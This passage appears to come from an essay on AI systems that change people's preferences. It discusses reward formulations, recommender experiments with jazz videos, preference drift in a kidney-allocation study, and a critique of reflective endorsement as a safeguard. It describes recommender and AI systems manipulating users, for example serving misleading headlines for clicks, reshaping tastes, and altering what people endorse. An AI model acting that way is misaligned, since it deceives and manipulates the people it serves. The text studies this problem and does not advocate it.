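The other three rules forbid the system to change people's preferences at all, make it consider only the immediate reward, or pick one reward function as the correct one. A system that considers only the immediate reward has no reason to invest in changing anyone, but it will still use misleading headlines, because they get clicks today and lose readers' trust only later. Judging by a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and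 keep him there.

The same numbers can describe Bob's conspiracy theories and Stockholm's charge, with dislike beforehand and approval afterwards. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in their own examples seem welcome. A formula that uses only the rewards therefore can't distinguish a good change from a bad one. It would need information about how the change came about, such as whether the system told the truth and whether the person could easily go back.

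Recommender systems can change the preferences they measure, but methods such as Thompson sampling treat an item's watch rate as a fixed number to be estimated. Suppose a site shows a group of people five jazz videos over a month and then finds that 30% of them watch a sixth. To measure how much of this interest it created, the site could show the sixth video to a second, randomly chosen group who had seen none of the others. If 15% of that group watch it, half of the first group's measured interest comes from the earlier showings. The first group may have discovered a taste they would be glad to have, or they may just have got used to jazz. The site could learn a little more by recommending no jazz to either group for six months and then testing both again. If the difference disappeared, that would suggest habit, while a lasting difference would fit learning better, though some bad habits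 last too.

Tastes also shift when no system is trying to change them. In the kidney experiment, Keswani and colleagues fitted separate models to each person's answers from different sessions, and the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others varied more or less at random. Prediction errors were 5–16% higher for people with the least stable preferences than for those with the most stable. So if users' tastes drift after a company launches a feature, the company can't assume that the feature caused the drift.

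Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow real changes of moral view and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction, but acknowledge that choices alone don't show which is which. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers should regulate how AI changes people's preferences, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and the system does not manipulate them. This is a better goal than treating every new taste as a discovery, but it gives designers a lot of power over which changes to allow. Endorsement is also an imperfect safeguard, because a system that can change what people want may change what they endorse. To detect this, designers would need to compare the system's users with people it had not influenced, who will be harder to find as more people use such systems.
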